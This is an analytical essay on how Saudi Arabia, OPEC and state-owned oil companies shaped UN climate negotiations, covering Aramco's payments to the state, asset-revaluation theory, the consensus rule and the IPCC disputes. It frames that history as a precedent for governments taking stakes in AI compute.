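# Petrostates, national oil companies and climate treaties as a precedent for public stakes in AI compute

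## How climate treaties are negotiated and what petrostates own

Governments began negotiating a climate treaty at the United Nations in 1991. Since then a small number of oil-exporting states, Saudi Arabia most persistently, have slowed the talks and weakened the resulting agreements. Most of these states own all or nearly all of their oil industries. Governments are now buying stakes in AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, while some researchers and officials call for international limits on the most capable models. Would governments that own AI compute resist limits on it as oil-owning governments resisted limits on carbon emissions?

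Whether petrostates are a useful precedent for public stakes in AI compute depends on why they behaved as they did in climate negotiations. They owned their oil companies, relied on the income, and negotiated under a rule that lets a few objectors hold up everyone else. To apply the precedent, we need to know how much of their behaviour came from ownership.

### The treaties and the bodies around them

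Governments adopted the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in 1992, and nearly every state later joined. Its members, or "parties", agreed to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a dangerous level but accepted no binding numerical limits on their emissions. Industrial countries took on heavier duties than developing ones. Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies count as developing countries under this division, however rich they have become. The parties also promised to consider the position of countries that depend heavily on fossil-fuel income. Negotiators discuss that promise under "response measures", the UNFCCC term for the economic effects of climate policy on other countries, including lost oil income.

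The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 introduced binding emissions caps for industrial countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels, to be met between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries accepted no caps, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia did not have to cut its own emissions, but it stood to lose oil sales because the caps applied to its customers.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party, rich or poor, submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge that it writes for itself and renews every five years. No international body can reject a weak NDC or fine a government for missing it. The parties share a goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The pledges together are not enough to meet this goal, so the parties argue every year about how to close the gap and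 whether to name fossil fuels in doing so.

Governments negotiate climate treaties at the Conference of the Parties, or COP, a yearly meeting of about two weeks. COP1 took place in Berlin in 1995 and COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Officials prepare the decisions at a mid-year session in Bonn and in the first week of the COP, and ministers take over in the second. They work from draft texts in which square brackets mark the disputed words. At the end, the conference president presents each text to a closing session and declares it adopted if no party formally objects. The talks use this consensus rule because governments never agreed on a voting procedure. The rule also applies to the agenda, so disputes over what to discuss can delay negotiations for days.

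Scientific advice comes from a separate organisation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Several hundred scientists assess the published literature for the panel, which does no research of its own, and produce a set of long reports every five to seven years. Government delegates then approve the summary of each report line by line, by consensus, with the authors in the room. Delegates cannot rewrite the underlying chapters this way, though few politicians read them.

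Almost no country negotiates alone. The largest bloc, the G77 and China, has more than 130 developing countries as members and tries to speak for all of them. They include both oil exporters and small island states that may lose their territory to the sea, so much of the bargaining over climate policy happens inside the group, before its spokesperson speaks in the main talks. The Arab Group has the 22 members of the Arab League, and Saudi Arabia often speaks for it. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a looser coalition formed in 2012, includes Saudi Arabia, China, India and others who want industrial countries to carry most of the burden. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, coordinates oil production, and its secretariat attends the climate talks as an observer rather than as a negotiating group. Its members do consult one another, though, and several also sit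 in the other three groups. Saudi Arabia belongs to all four, which gives its delegates several chances to shape or hold back the same text.

### What the state owns

A national oil company is an oil and gas company that a state owns wholly or mainly. Saudi Aramco is the biggest. American companies built it, and the Saudi government bought them out in stages during the 1970s. Aramco listed on the stock market in 2019, but the state still owns about 97.5 percent of it. According to Saudi Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*, the government held 81.48 percent of the shares at the end of that year, and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), held a further 16 percent together with its companies. Public investors held 2.48 percent.

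Money passes from such a company to its government as dividends, royalties and taxes. A dividend is the shareholder's portion of the profit. A royalty is a charge on what the company produces, due whether or not it makes a profit that year, and income tax is a charge on the profit itself; in Aramco's case the rate is 50 percent on oil production and 20 percent on refining, chemicals and some gas. Only the dividend requires the government to own anything. The accounts in Saudi Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* give the amounts that the parent company paid to the government, in billions of Saudi riyals (3.75 riyals to the dollar):

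| Payment | 2024 | 2025 | Does it depend on owning shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 381.4 | 261.2 | Yes |
| Income taxes | 176.5 | 197.3 | No |
| Royalties | 188.0 | 139.6 | No |
| Total | 745.9 | 598.1 | |

If the Saudi government had sold all its Aramco shares before 2025 and kept the same tax and royalty rules, it would still have collected 337 billion riyals from the company that year, or 56 percent of what it actually received. That share is on the low side because Aramco settled another 130 billion riyals of income tax by offsetting it against money the government owed the company. Including that sum, taxes and royalties come to about 64 percent. The Saudi treasury would therefore still have a very large interest in the world's continued use of oil even if Aramco were fully private.

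The treasury's interest also differs somewhat from the company's. Over the first nine months of 2026, Aramco's net income rose 34.2 percent while the government's oil revenue fell 1.3 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026). In 2025, the average price Aramco got for its crude dropped about 14 percent, but its royalty payments dropped 26 percent, partly because the effective royalty rate fell with the price.

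The government also does not need its shares to control output. It sets the kingdom's maximum crude production, which Saudi Aramco describes as a sovereign power that the government may use for any reason. *Decarbonising states as owners* (Babić and Dixon, 2022) distinguishes between the state as regulator and the state as owner. Most writing on climate policy treats the state as a regulator that makes rules for the market from outside. Many states are also owners in that market, and then they have to shrink an industry in which they have invested. Babić and Dixon see this as an opportunity as well as a conflict, since an owner can decide to invest less without regulating anybody.

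States control around half of the world's oil and gas reserves, produce more than half of its fossil fuels and make roughly 40 percent of the investment in the sector, according to figures collected by Babić and Dixon. Carbon Majors, a database maintained by the think tank InfluenceMap, traces carbon dioxide to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. In its 2024 data, published in January 2026, state-controlled companies account for 57 percent of global fossil emissions. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* lists the five largest emitters as Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom. All five are state-controlled, and together they accounted for 18 percent of the world total, compared with 5.5 percent for the five largest investor-owned companies, which include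 ExxonMobil. The gap between state-owned and investor-owned companies is much smaller over the long run. Since the Industrial Revolution, their shares are 31 percent and 24 percent respectively, according to the Carbon Majors figures in Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

These numbers do not measure petrostate power. Two of the top five are coal producers, one owned by China and the other by India. Both states own a great deal of fossil-fuel production, but neither depends on it for government income or on fossil-fuel exports for its economy.

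### What the state depends on

Fossil-fuel dependence is the share of a state's income, exports or jobs that comes from fossil fuels, whoever owns the companies. A petrostate is a state whose budget, exports and political order all depend heavily on oil and gas income. Saudi Arabia fits this definition, though less closely than it once did. Oil brought in 606.5 billion of the government's 1,111.8 billion riyals of revenue in 2025, or just under 55 percent, down from 60 percent the year before, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q4 of FY 2025*. The share was 52 percent for the first nine months of 2026, according to ministry figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3* (2026), and 45 percent in the third quarter alone. Oil also makes up about 70 percent of the country's goods exports.

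Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026) reports that non-oil revenue exceeded oil revenue in the third quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2020. The Saudi state still depends on oil. Part of the change came from a 23 percent fall in oil revenue compared with the same quarter of 2025, and the government ran a deficit of 84 billion riyals in those three months. Sales taxes are the largest source of non-oil revenue, and many of the people who pay them draw a government salary. The public wage bill was 574.5 billion riyals in 2025, almost as much as that year's oil revenue.

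In *Global Decarbonization in Fossil Fuel Export-Dependent Economies*, a paper for the UN Development Programme, Jensen (2023) used mainly World Bank data to identify 40 economies in which rents from oil, gas and coal averaged more than 3 percent of GDP between 2015 and 2019. Rent is the income from a resource above the cost of producing it, where that cost includes a normal return on capital. If a barrel sells for $69 and costs $10 to produce, the rent is $59. Among the economies with full data, rents averaged 14.3 percent of GDP, while fossil fuels averaged 61 percent of exports and probably supplied about a third of government revenue.

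Three percent is a low threshold. The list includes Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Kuwait and Russia, but also Norway, Malaysia, Ghana and Colombia, not all of which are petrostates in the ordinary sense. Thirty-one of the 40 are low- or middle-income countries, and most of those have saved little. The United States, the world's largest oil producer, is absent because oil rents are a very small share of its huge economy. Jensen's test doesn't depend on who owns the companies, so the list also includes countries such as Papua New Guinea, where ExxonMobil operates the main gas-export project and the state has only a minority share.

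Jensen then estimated what these countries would lose if the world cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. Jensen projected oil demand and prices to 2040 on a path to net-zero emissions by 2050 and under governments' stated policies, then compared the rents. On the net-zero path, the 40 countries would lose $12 trillion to $14 trillion in present value between 2023 and 2040, which is more than 60 percent of their expected oil rents and more than their combined yearly GDP. The estimate leaves out gas and coal. It also does not measure what signing any particular treaty would cost, because cheap electric cars could eliminate some of the same income without a treaty, and no COP decision has come close to enforcing the net-zero path. Still, it gives an idea of what a finance minister in Riyadh or Baghdad might fear from successful climate talks.

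A government's public stake in an asset is whatever the government itself would lose if the asset fell in value, whether through shares, taxes, loans or guarantees. Ownership is one source of such a stake. Saudi Arabia both owns its oil and depends on it, so the Saudi record alone cannot separate the effects of ownership from those of dependence. Separating them requires comparing countries that have one without the other, or much more of one than the other.

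### AI compute and frontier limits

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, run on specialised chips in data centres, and that number is a rough measure of the computing used. Frontier limits are agreed restrictions on training or developing the most capable models. For example, a cap on the operations in a single training run would restrict how the owners of the largest data centres could use them. A government can acquire a public stake in compute by the same routes as in oil, and in Saudi Arabia some of the same institutions are involved. In October 2025 Saudi Aramco signed a non-binding agreement to buy a significant minority stake in Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF).

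## Why an asset owner would block a treaty: the theory

Scholars of international relations have usually explained weak climate agreements by free riding. Every country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it helped pay for one, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others. If most governments reason this way, little gets done, even though all of them would prefer a strong treaty to none.

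The free-rider account fits Saudi Arabia badly. A free rider wants everyone else to cut emissions, but the Saudi government would have been better off if nobody had cut anything, because its customers faced the Kyoto caps. A government in that position has a reason to stop other countries from acting, which a free rider never has.

Scholars dispute how much free riding explains elsewhere. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, drew on statistics, archives and interviews and found the evidence for it weak. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that the 2020 study tested the wrong predictions, because standard models of collective action do not imply that governments will match one another's policies or do nothing without a formal agreement. Aklin and Mildenberger defended their finding in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence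 for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The dispute concerns countries that want a treaty but dislike its cost, so it has little bearing on countries that would rather have no treaty.

### How climate policy changes what assets are worth

In 2021, the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale proposed a theory called asset revaluation for the second kind of country. They define an asset as anything that produces wealth, including a coal miner's skills as well as the mine. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, add to warming when people use them. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses and fisheries, lose value as the planet warms.

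Many owners hold both assets that contribute to climate change and assets that it threatens, and an oil rig in a hurricane zone is both at once. Colgan, Green and Hale therefore place owners on a spectrum, according to the mix they hold and how much it would cost to change it. An investment fund can sell its oil shares quickly, but Saudi Arabia would find it hard to leave the oil business without a large loss on its reserves. An owner that can't easily get out of its assets will fight harder to protect them.

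Burning fossil fuels lowers the value of houses on low-lying coasts, and policies that limit emissions to protect those coasts lower the value of oil fields. Wealthier owners have more political power, partly because they can pay for lobbying. The five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. Governments are also reluctant to damage an important industry, even when nobody lobbies them. A policy that shrinks the oil industry weakens its ability to resist the next policy, which may be why oil exporters contest even minor wording in climate agreements.

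Most economic conflicts are about having somewhat more or less. If a tariff makes avocados expensive, people buy something else. Colgan, Green and Hale call a conflict "existential" when an actor could lose the whole of something central to it. One of their examples is Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people, where a coal mine and power plants employ 8,000. Without coal, the town as its residents know it would end. The Marshall Islands face the same kind of loss if the sea keeps rising, and compromise is difficult when both sides believe their survival is at stake.

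In this theory, a government's position abroad reflects the balance of owners at home. Canada has a large oil industry but also many people and firms with other interests, so Canadians fight over climate policy among themselves. Saudi Arabia has much less of that conflict, so its government can negotiate with an almost undivided interest in oil.

### Who is on the other side

The theory explains why fossil-fuel owners resist better than it explains who opposes them. Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, doubts that owners of vulnerable assets will ever matter much. If they did, the low-lying Netherlands should lead the world on climate policy, but it has been lukewarm. The Maldives has campaigned eloquently in the UN talks while its emissions rose from 0.77 to 3.04 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person between 1990 and 2016. Timing is a deeper problem. Emissions take a decade or more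 to have their full effect, and replacing a country's gas boilers, for example, takes another decade. By the time coastal owners feel that their survival is at stake, it is too late to save their property by cutting emissions. Paterson suggests that the theory replace owners of vulnerable assets with owners of "climate saving assets", such as wind farms and railways, who make money from the transition and have a growing business to defend.

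Green's later book, *Existential Politics* (2025), describes climate politics as a struggle over whose assets survive. In an interview with the climate news outlet Drilled, Green named three groups of owners, those with fossil, vulnerable and green assets. The book criticizes governments for spending thirty years "managing tons" (measuring, pricing and offsetting emissions) while fossil-fuel owners kept their wealth and influence. Green would rather use tax, trade and investment rules to weaken these owners and strengthen the owners of green assets.

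Some of this has happened. Green notes in *It's Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* that Ford and General Motors, whose industry once resisted climate policy, lobbied to keep the $7,500 American tax credit for electric cars. The credit ended anyway. Zissis Marmarelis, reviewing the book in *International Affairs*, called it "more of a provocation than a verdict" and found its case for industrial policy the most convincing part.

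Green's remedies are better suited to ExxonMobil than to Saudi Aramco. A higher corporate tax moves money from private owners to a government. But when Aramco pays more tax to the Saudi treasury, nearly all the money comes out of dividends that the treasury and the Saudi wealth fund would have received.

Gazmararian and Milner (2022), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming*, object that the theory does not predict which assets are vulnerable. Coastal property is not always at risk, for example, since the sea is forecast to retreat from Juneau, Alaska. Using an economic model that compares each location's income with and without warming, they find that some countries may gain, including the oil exporters Russia, Canada and Norway. Nigeria, another oil exporter, faces losses. They also find that after climate disasters, countries facing damage are more likely to adopt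 policies to cut emissions, while fossil-fuel wealth does not consistently predict those policies. This is evidence against explaining climate politics through fossil-fuel owners alone, but it covers only domestic policy, and a government that builds solar farms at home can still block a treaty.

Jacobin's *We Can't Rely on Green Capital for Decarbonization* (2026) questions whether green owners form a group, since the same banks and funds invest in both oil and solar power. Much of what decarbonisation needs is also unprofitable. Carbon removal, for instance, leaves waste that somebody has to dispose of. The essay concludes that governments should own and build more of the system, which assumes that a public owner would behave better than a private one.

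### When the owner is the state

Babić and Dixon give reasons to doubt that assumption and some reasons to accept it. Officials who manage a state's fossil-fuel investments may resist climate policy from inside the government. In China, for example, several levels of government own coal plants, and some of the opposition to closing them has come from within the state.

Babić and Dixon collected 7,680 cases from 2021 in which a state owned part of a company in a carbon-intensive industry. They weighted each holding by the company's revenue, so their totals measure the size of the businesses rather than the value of the shares. Almost 78 percent of the total was in majority stakes and only about 8 percent in small financial holdings, which a government can sell easily. Majority stakes made up 99.8 percent of Saudi Arabia's total. Norway was the exception among the large owners, with three-quarters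 of its total in small holdings, mostly abroad. The revenue-weighted holdings of Kuwait and Azerbaijan each exceeded a year of the country's GDP. The rulers of such countries depend on oil income for their legitimacy, and Babić and Dixon don't expect them to give it up quickly.

The opposite view starts from the fact that owners give orders. A government that controls an energy company can tell it to put climate goals ahead of profit, veto new fossil-fuel projects or carry the financial risk of building something cleaner. Babić and Dixon describe three things such an owner can do:

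- It can sell its fossil-fuel assets, as Norway's wealth fund did with its shares in oil and gas exploration companies. This is the easiest course and achieves the least, because the buyer may go on producing.
- It can redirect the company. The Danish state-controlled utility Ørsted sold nearly all its fossil-fuel assets within a decade and moved into renewable power. Another Danish state company bought its oil and gas infrastructure.
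- It can keep the assets and close them down. This cuts emissions most and costs the owner most. Engie, a French utility in which the state holds shares, helped close the Hazelwood coal plant in Australia in 2017 but sold many of its other coal plants to companies that kept them running.

Research on electricity companies is mixed. Some studies that Babić and Dixon review find that state-owned generators invest more in renewables than private ones, but an older study found that renewable-energy rules in American states had less effect on publicly owned utilities.

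The two views are compatible. Ownership lets a government overrule a company, which removes one obstacle to change, but it does not replace the lost income. If the Saudi government ordered Aramco to cut output to meet a climate target, it would lose as much revenue as if a treaty had forced the same cut. Denmark could afford to redirect Ørsted because the Danish state did not depend on revenue from Ørsted's gas. Public ownership is therefore likely to help where the state has other income, and to help much less in a petrostate.

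### When obstruction pays

A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is an illustration only, with invented figures, and comes from none of the works above. A government gains from obstructing a treaty when

p(L − B − S) − C > 0

Here L is what the state would lose under the treaty, and B is what it would gain from the treaty preventing harm such as deadly heatwaves. S is any compensation other countries would pay it for accepting, p is the chance that its obstruction changes the outcome, and C is the diplomatic damage it suffers from obstructing, whether or not it succeeds.

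Suppose a treaty would cost an oil exporter $20 billion a year for 30 years. That adds up to $600 billion, but a government cares less about money it will lose in 2050 than about money it will lose next year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, each year's loss counts for about 5 percent less than the loss of the year before. The present cost is then

L = 20 × (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $307 billion

Now suppose the country would gain $50 billion from a safer climate, nobody offers compensation, and obstruction costs $1 billion in lost goodwill and favours. Blocking the treaty would be worth $257 billion, so the government should try even if it has only one chance in 250 of success.

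Most obstruction only delays an agreement, but delay is valuable too, and it is much easier to achieve than defeat, particularly under the consensus rule. If the treaty has a fixed end date, a year's delay spares the country the first payment, which is worth $20 billion divided by 1.05, or about $19 billion today. If the 30 years start a year later instead, the saving is about $15 billion. In the $19 billion case, subtracting $3 billion for the climate benefits that the country forgoes in the meantime leaves $16 billion. At the same diplomatic cost of $1 billion, obstruction is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of working.

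A more impatient government has even more reason to focus on delay. At a 10 percent discount rate, the present cost of the whole treaty falls from $307 billion to about $189 billion, but the value of avoiding the first payment barely changes, at $18 billion.

Compensation could in principle end the obstruction. In this example, a single country would have to be paid $257 billion, or nearly $17 billion a year for 30 years. Colgan, Green and Hale recall that the British Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, whereas bargaining in the United States failed and ended in civil war. Payments between states are harder still, because an oil exporter must trust that foreign governments will be paying decades from now. The prospect of compensation can also encourage obstruction, because a government that would accept the treaty as it stands may hold it up to see what others will offer.

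The model assumes that a government is a single decision-maker with known gains and losses, but no government is. It also counts only money, so it leaves out how delay affects power. A year's delay leaves the oil industry richer and better able to win another. B can also be negative, because for a country that expects to benefit from warming, as Russia may, a successful treaty would add to the loss.

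### What ownership adds to taxation

The loss L depends on how much of the oil industry's profit reaches the state. Call the tax rate on profit t and the state's share of the company s. When the company loses a dollar of profit, the state loses t in tax. The remaining 1 − t belonged to the shareholders, and the state bears its share of that as well. The state's total share of the lost dollar is

t + (1 − t)s

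Norway taxes oil profits heavily and owns most of Equinor, the national oil company. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent, then a special tax of 71.8 percent on what is left, for a total of 78 percent. The state also refunds much of the tax value of losses, so it shares in losses as well as profits. Equinor's *Our shareholders* puts the state's holding at 67.0 percent on 30 September 2026. The state therefore bears about 93 cents (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.67) of each dollar of profit that Equinor loses in Norwegian waters. It would still bear 78 cents if it sold all its shares.

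Ownership matters more where taxes are lower:

| Case | Tax rate | State's shareholding | State's share of lost profit without ownership | With ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor, in Norwegian waters | 78% | 67% | 78% | 93% |
| Saudi Aramco, oil production | 50% | 97.5% | 50% | 99% |
| Invented company with ordinary taxes | 20% | 67% | 20% | 74% |

The Saudi row leaves out royalties, which would raise the 50 percent figure. The last row is closest to an AI data centre, which pays no special resource tax.

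Owning shares changes a government's decision only when the costs and benefits of obstruction are already close. If the $20 billion annual loss in the example fell on a state in Norway's position, with both the taxes and the shares, the present cost would be $307 billion. Without the shares, the state would lose about $17 billion a year, at a present cost of $259 billion. After subtracting the same $50 billion in climate benefits, both versions of the state would find obstruction worthwhile at odds of one in 200. A large stake is also not enough by itself to make a state obstruct, since Norway has not fought the climate talks as Saudi Arabia has.

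The formula leaves out a third channel, direct ownership of oil and gas fields. The Norwegian state holds shares in 183 production licences alongside the companies. The original 2026 budget forecast 291.5 billion kroner from taxes, 193.0 billion from these direct holdings and only 25.8 billion from Equinor's dividends, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. If the state held 30 percent of a field directly and Equinor held the rest, the state would bear about 95 percent of any lost profit. If a private company held the rest instead, the state would bear about 85 percent.

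The formula has two other limitations. First, governments choose their tax rates, and one that owns nearly all of a company can set a low tax and collect the rest as dividends. If it sold the shares, it might well raise the tax. Second, private shareholders may persuade a government to obstruct a treaty even if it bears little of the loss, and they have the most to lose in exactly those cases.

### When a limit makes producers richer

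Whether a treaty costs an oil exporter money depends on what the treaty limits. If importing countries tax oil, their consumers pay more and buy less, the price that producers receive falls, and the importing governments keep the tax. If producers agree to pump less, buyers compete for a smaller supply, the price rises, and the producers keep the extra money. OPEC members restrict output for this reason.

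A producer that sells 100 barrels a day at $69 each and spends $10 on each one earns a daily rent of $5,900. A production limit that cuts its output to 90 barrels leaves it no worse off if the price rises to about $75.60, an increase of less than 10 percent. If the price rises by 20 percent, the rent from those 90 barrels is about $6,550, which makes L negative in the model. Unless warming itself benefits the country by more than the limit does, its government has no reason to obstruct the treaty and might even campaign for it.

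Norway's budget shows how strongly prices affect a producer's income. During 2026 the government raised its forecast of the year's average oil price from $67 to $91 a barrel, and its gas forecast from $10.40 to $14 per million British thermal units, as AOG Digital reported. By May, the forecast for petroleum tax payments had risen from roughly 300 billion kroner to the 386 billion reported by Norwegian Petroleum. No climate treaty caused that increase, and it did not require Norway to cut production.

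A producer would still worry about how long the gain would last. High prices encourage people to buy electric cars and countries outside the agreement to pump more. Producers would also quarrel over who has to cut, and each would prefer a limit that falls mainly on its competitors. But the climate treaties have never set production quotas. The Kyoto caps and most national pledges under the Paris Agreement limit emissions where people burn the fuel, so importing countries keep the money when they charge for those emissions.

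## The negotiating record from 1991 to 2018

Oil exporters were still objecting to the first climate treaty when the chair adopted it in New York in May 1992. Delegates from a handful of countries, mostly OPEC members, waved their nameplates to ask for the floor. In e-mc2.gr's *$170,000 a minute*, Alden Meyer, who was in the room, recalls that the chair, the French diplomat Jean Ripert, had to ignore the Saudis and the Kuwaitis. Over the next three years, the same countries made it much harder for later chairs to ignore their objections.

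### Draft rule 42

The new convention required its parties to agree on rules of procedure at COP1 in 1995, and to adopt them by consensus. The UN climate secretariat modeled its draft on a recent treaty on hazardous waste. Draft rule 42 allowed the parties to decide by a two-thirds vote if every effort to reach consensus failed. UN treaties commonly include such a last resort, and the negotiators of 1991 and 1992 had worked under one but never used it.

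*The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge 2024) describes how OPEC members began, before COP1, to insist on consensus for all substantive decisions. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led, with support from Nigeria, Iran and others. Adopting the rules itself required consensus, so they could block them simply by refusing to agree. The issue was urgent because Germany and the small island states had each proposed a draft protocol with binding emission targets for industrial countries, and COP1 was about to decide whether to negotiate one. The lawyers Sebastian Oberthür and Hermann Ott wrote at the time that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "to preserve their ability to block any strong international agreement".

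Farhana Yamin, who was working with the island states, fears that she gave Saudi delegates the idea. Few delegates had read the draft rule when she remarked at a briefing, with Saudi delegates listening, that the islands' proposal would pass more easily without consensus. "They would have worked it out eventually," she told Chemnick (2018) in *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years*.

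American lobbyists, some of them working for private companies, also helped oil-owning states with their tactics. Don Pearlman, a Washington lawyer and former Reagan administration official, ran a lobby group called the Climate Council and kept its clients secret. Pearlman and lobbyists from the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, passed notes to Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates during meetings and sometimes whispered in their ears. The Argentine chair, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, eventually barred everyone without a government badge from the floor.

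Rich countries contributed to the deadlock too. The United States and France insisted on consensus for decisions about money, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. The United States and some EU countries refused a compromise that would have required a majority of both donors and recipients. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters vote on all decisions, including those about money. Developing countries liked the idea, but donors could never have accepted it because the recipients would always have outvoted them.

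COP1 ended without an agreement on voting. The parties used a secret ballot to choose the secretariat's location, but Estrada insisted that this was "not a decision or a vote". Every year, the parties still apply the draft rules as if they had adopted them, except for rule 42 on voting.

Consensus gave a small group of countries more power than a voting rule would have. If all 198 of today's parties voted, 67 would have to oppose a proposal to defeat it under a two-thirds rule, and 25 under a seven-eighths rule, an option that negotiators listed in 1996. OPEC had 11 members in 2004, too few to defeat a proposal alone under either rule. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) reports that two or three determined countries can be enough under consensus.

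This is a near-veto rather than a veto because nobody has defined consensus. The president of a COP decides whether an objection counts, and a lone objector may lose. Six countries stopped the Copenhagen Accord from being adopted in 2009, but in Cancún a year later, the Mexican president of COP16 overruled Bolivia. In Paris in 2015, the French president of COP21 declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak.

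OPEC is no longer the only obstacle to a voting rule. The parties can amend the convention by a three-quarters vote, and in 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed to add a voting rule that way. Too few governments supported the proposal, and the parties have not discussed it since 2018. Depledge also points out that the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule. But the lack of a rule let a few objectors weaken or postpone many decisions.

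### The science in Madrid and Geneva

In November 1995, delegates from about 100 governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second assessment. The American climate scientist Benjamin Santer led the chapter on the causes of the warming. The chapter concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Mohammad Al-Sabban, an economist from the Saudi petroleum ministry, wanted that sentence removed.

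Santer recalls Al-Sabban telling him that a scientist's job there was to serve governments, not to have an independent opinion. Santer called a meeting to settle the objections, and it ran through the night. The Saudi delegation stayed away, and the next day Al-Sabban raised the same objections in the full session. By then the delegates who had shared them had changed their minds. Saudi Arabia gave in when it faced a footnote that would name it as the only country opposed.

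The fight then moved to the climate talks, where OPEC countries in 1996 opposed a paragraph that called the IPCC assessment a basis for urgent action. Depledge and colleagues report that the exasperated chair of the science committee asked for a show of hands, and that eleven countries, most of them OPEC members, were against the paragraph and more than 100 were for it. At least 90 percent of those voting were in favor, enough to pass even under a seven-eighths rule. But the talks had no voting rule, so the parties dropped the paragraph.

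At COP2 in Geneva the same year, ministers got around the objectors by issuing a declaration that supported the science and binding targets. The COP formally recognised the declaration, while OPEC and other opponents recorded their reservations. After that defeat, OPEC stopped trying to block the protocol directly and looked for allies among the developing countries, according to *An Analysis of the Role of OPEC as a G77 Member* (Dessai, 2004). Dessai wrote the study for the environmental group WWF, using published histories and ten confidential interviews, mostly with G77 delegates.

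### From compensation to diversification aid

OPEC already had a legal basis for its claims in Article 4.8 of the convention, where the parties promised to consider countries that depend on fossil-fuel income, such as Saudi Arabia. OPEC had obtained that promise in 1992 in exchange for its support. The same sentence also covers developing countries that climate change itself harms, such as Bangladesh and low-lying islands, and asks the parties to consider funding, insurance and technology for both groups.

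Before the 1997 Kyoto conference, OPEC countries proposed a fund to compensate developing countries for the harm that rich countries' climate policies did to them. The G77 included the fund in its common position to keep OPEC's support. Industrial countries rejected it, but OPEC secured two articles of the Kyoto Protocol, 2.3 and 3.14, under which industrial countries must "strive" to limit the economic damage their policies do to others.

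OPEC's secretary general, Rilwanu Lukman, told COP6 in 2000 that independent studies put OPEC countries' losses from the Kyoto Protocol at tens of billions of dollars a year. A review by Jon Barnett and colleagues, which Dessai reprints in part, found that estimates ranged from insignificant to serious depending on the assumptions. OPEC's own model produced a higher estimate because it started from high oil demand and assumed that countries would meet their targets by cutting carbon dioxide alone, although the protocol covered six gases. According to the review, OPEC might have cancelled the loss entirely by restricting its output.

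By 2001 the demand had shifted from compensation towards help with economic diversification, meaning building up industries other than oil. At COP7 in Marrakech the parties created a Special Climate Change Fund to pay for adaptation, for technology transfer and for diversification in oil-exporting countries. Two years later the EU refused to pay for diversification, saying that the laws of some member states forbade it. The whole G77, including China and Argentina, took OPEC's side because it wanted to stop rich countries from going back on the Marrakech deal.

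The parties postponed the question of diversification to COP10, in Buenos Aires in December 2004, where it again became entangled with aid for the poorest countries. In *OPEC Puts Self Interest Ahead of G77 Solidarity* (2004), Climate Action Network complained that OPEC was holding the least developed countries "hostage". *OPEC Hinders Aid for the Developing World* (Valente, 2004) reports that WWF's Jennifer Morgan told the Argentine press that OPEC behaved like "a fox in the henhouse" within the G77.

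OPEC delayed decisions on adaptation by demanding equal progress on response measures. Donors were willing to discuss money for flood defences but would not pay Saudi Arabia for lost oil sales, so decisions that covered both stalled. "They mixed the two up at the beginning," said Saleemul Huq, who directed a climate research centre in Bangladesh, and poor countries then struggled to separate the two issues. The countries partly succeeded in 2001, when the Marrakech conference set up a separate fund for the least developed countries.

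OPEC was not the only cause of the delay in aid. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States, the EU and Australia spent years resisting a separate place for adaptation in the talks. Industrial countries also called for further studies and argued that it was uncertain which damage came from climate change. Nobody has worked out how much sooner the aid would have arrived without the link to oil income.

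OPEC's position inside the G77 helped it keep the two issues together. Its delegates chaired the group in six of the eleven years from 1994 to 2004. The chair rotates among regions, but the cost of the work favoured oil exporters over poorer members. Big countries such as China and India could influence the group without chairing it. Delegates told Dessai that OPEC countries sometimes spoke for the G77 without a mandate, and that Saudi Arabia sometimes missed meetings, which left the group without a position. The small island states began speaking straight after the G77 chair to correct anything said in their name.

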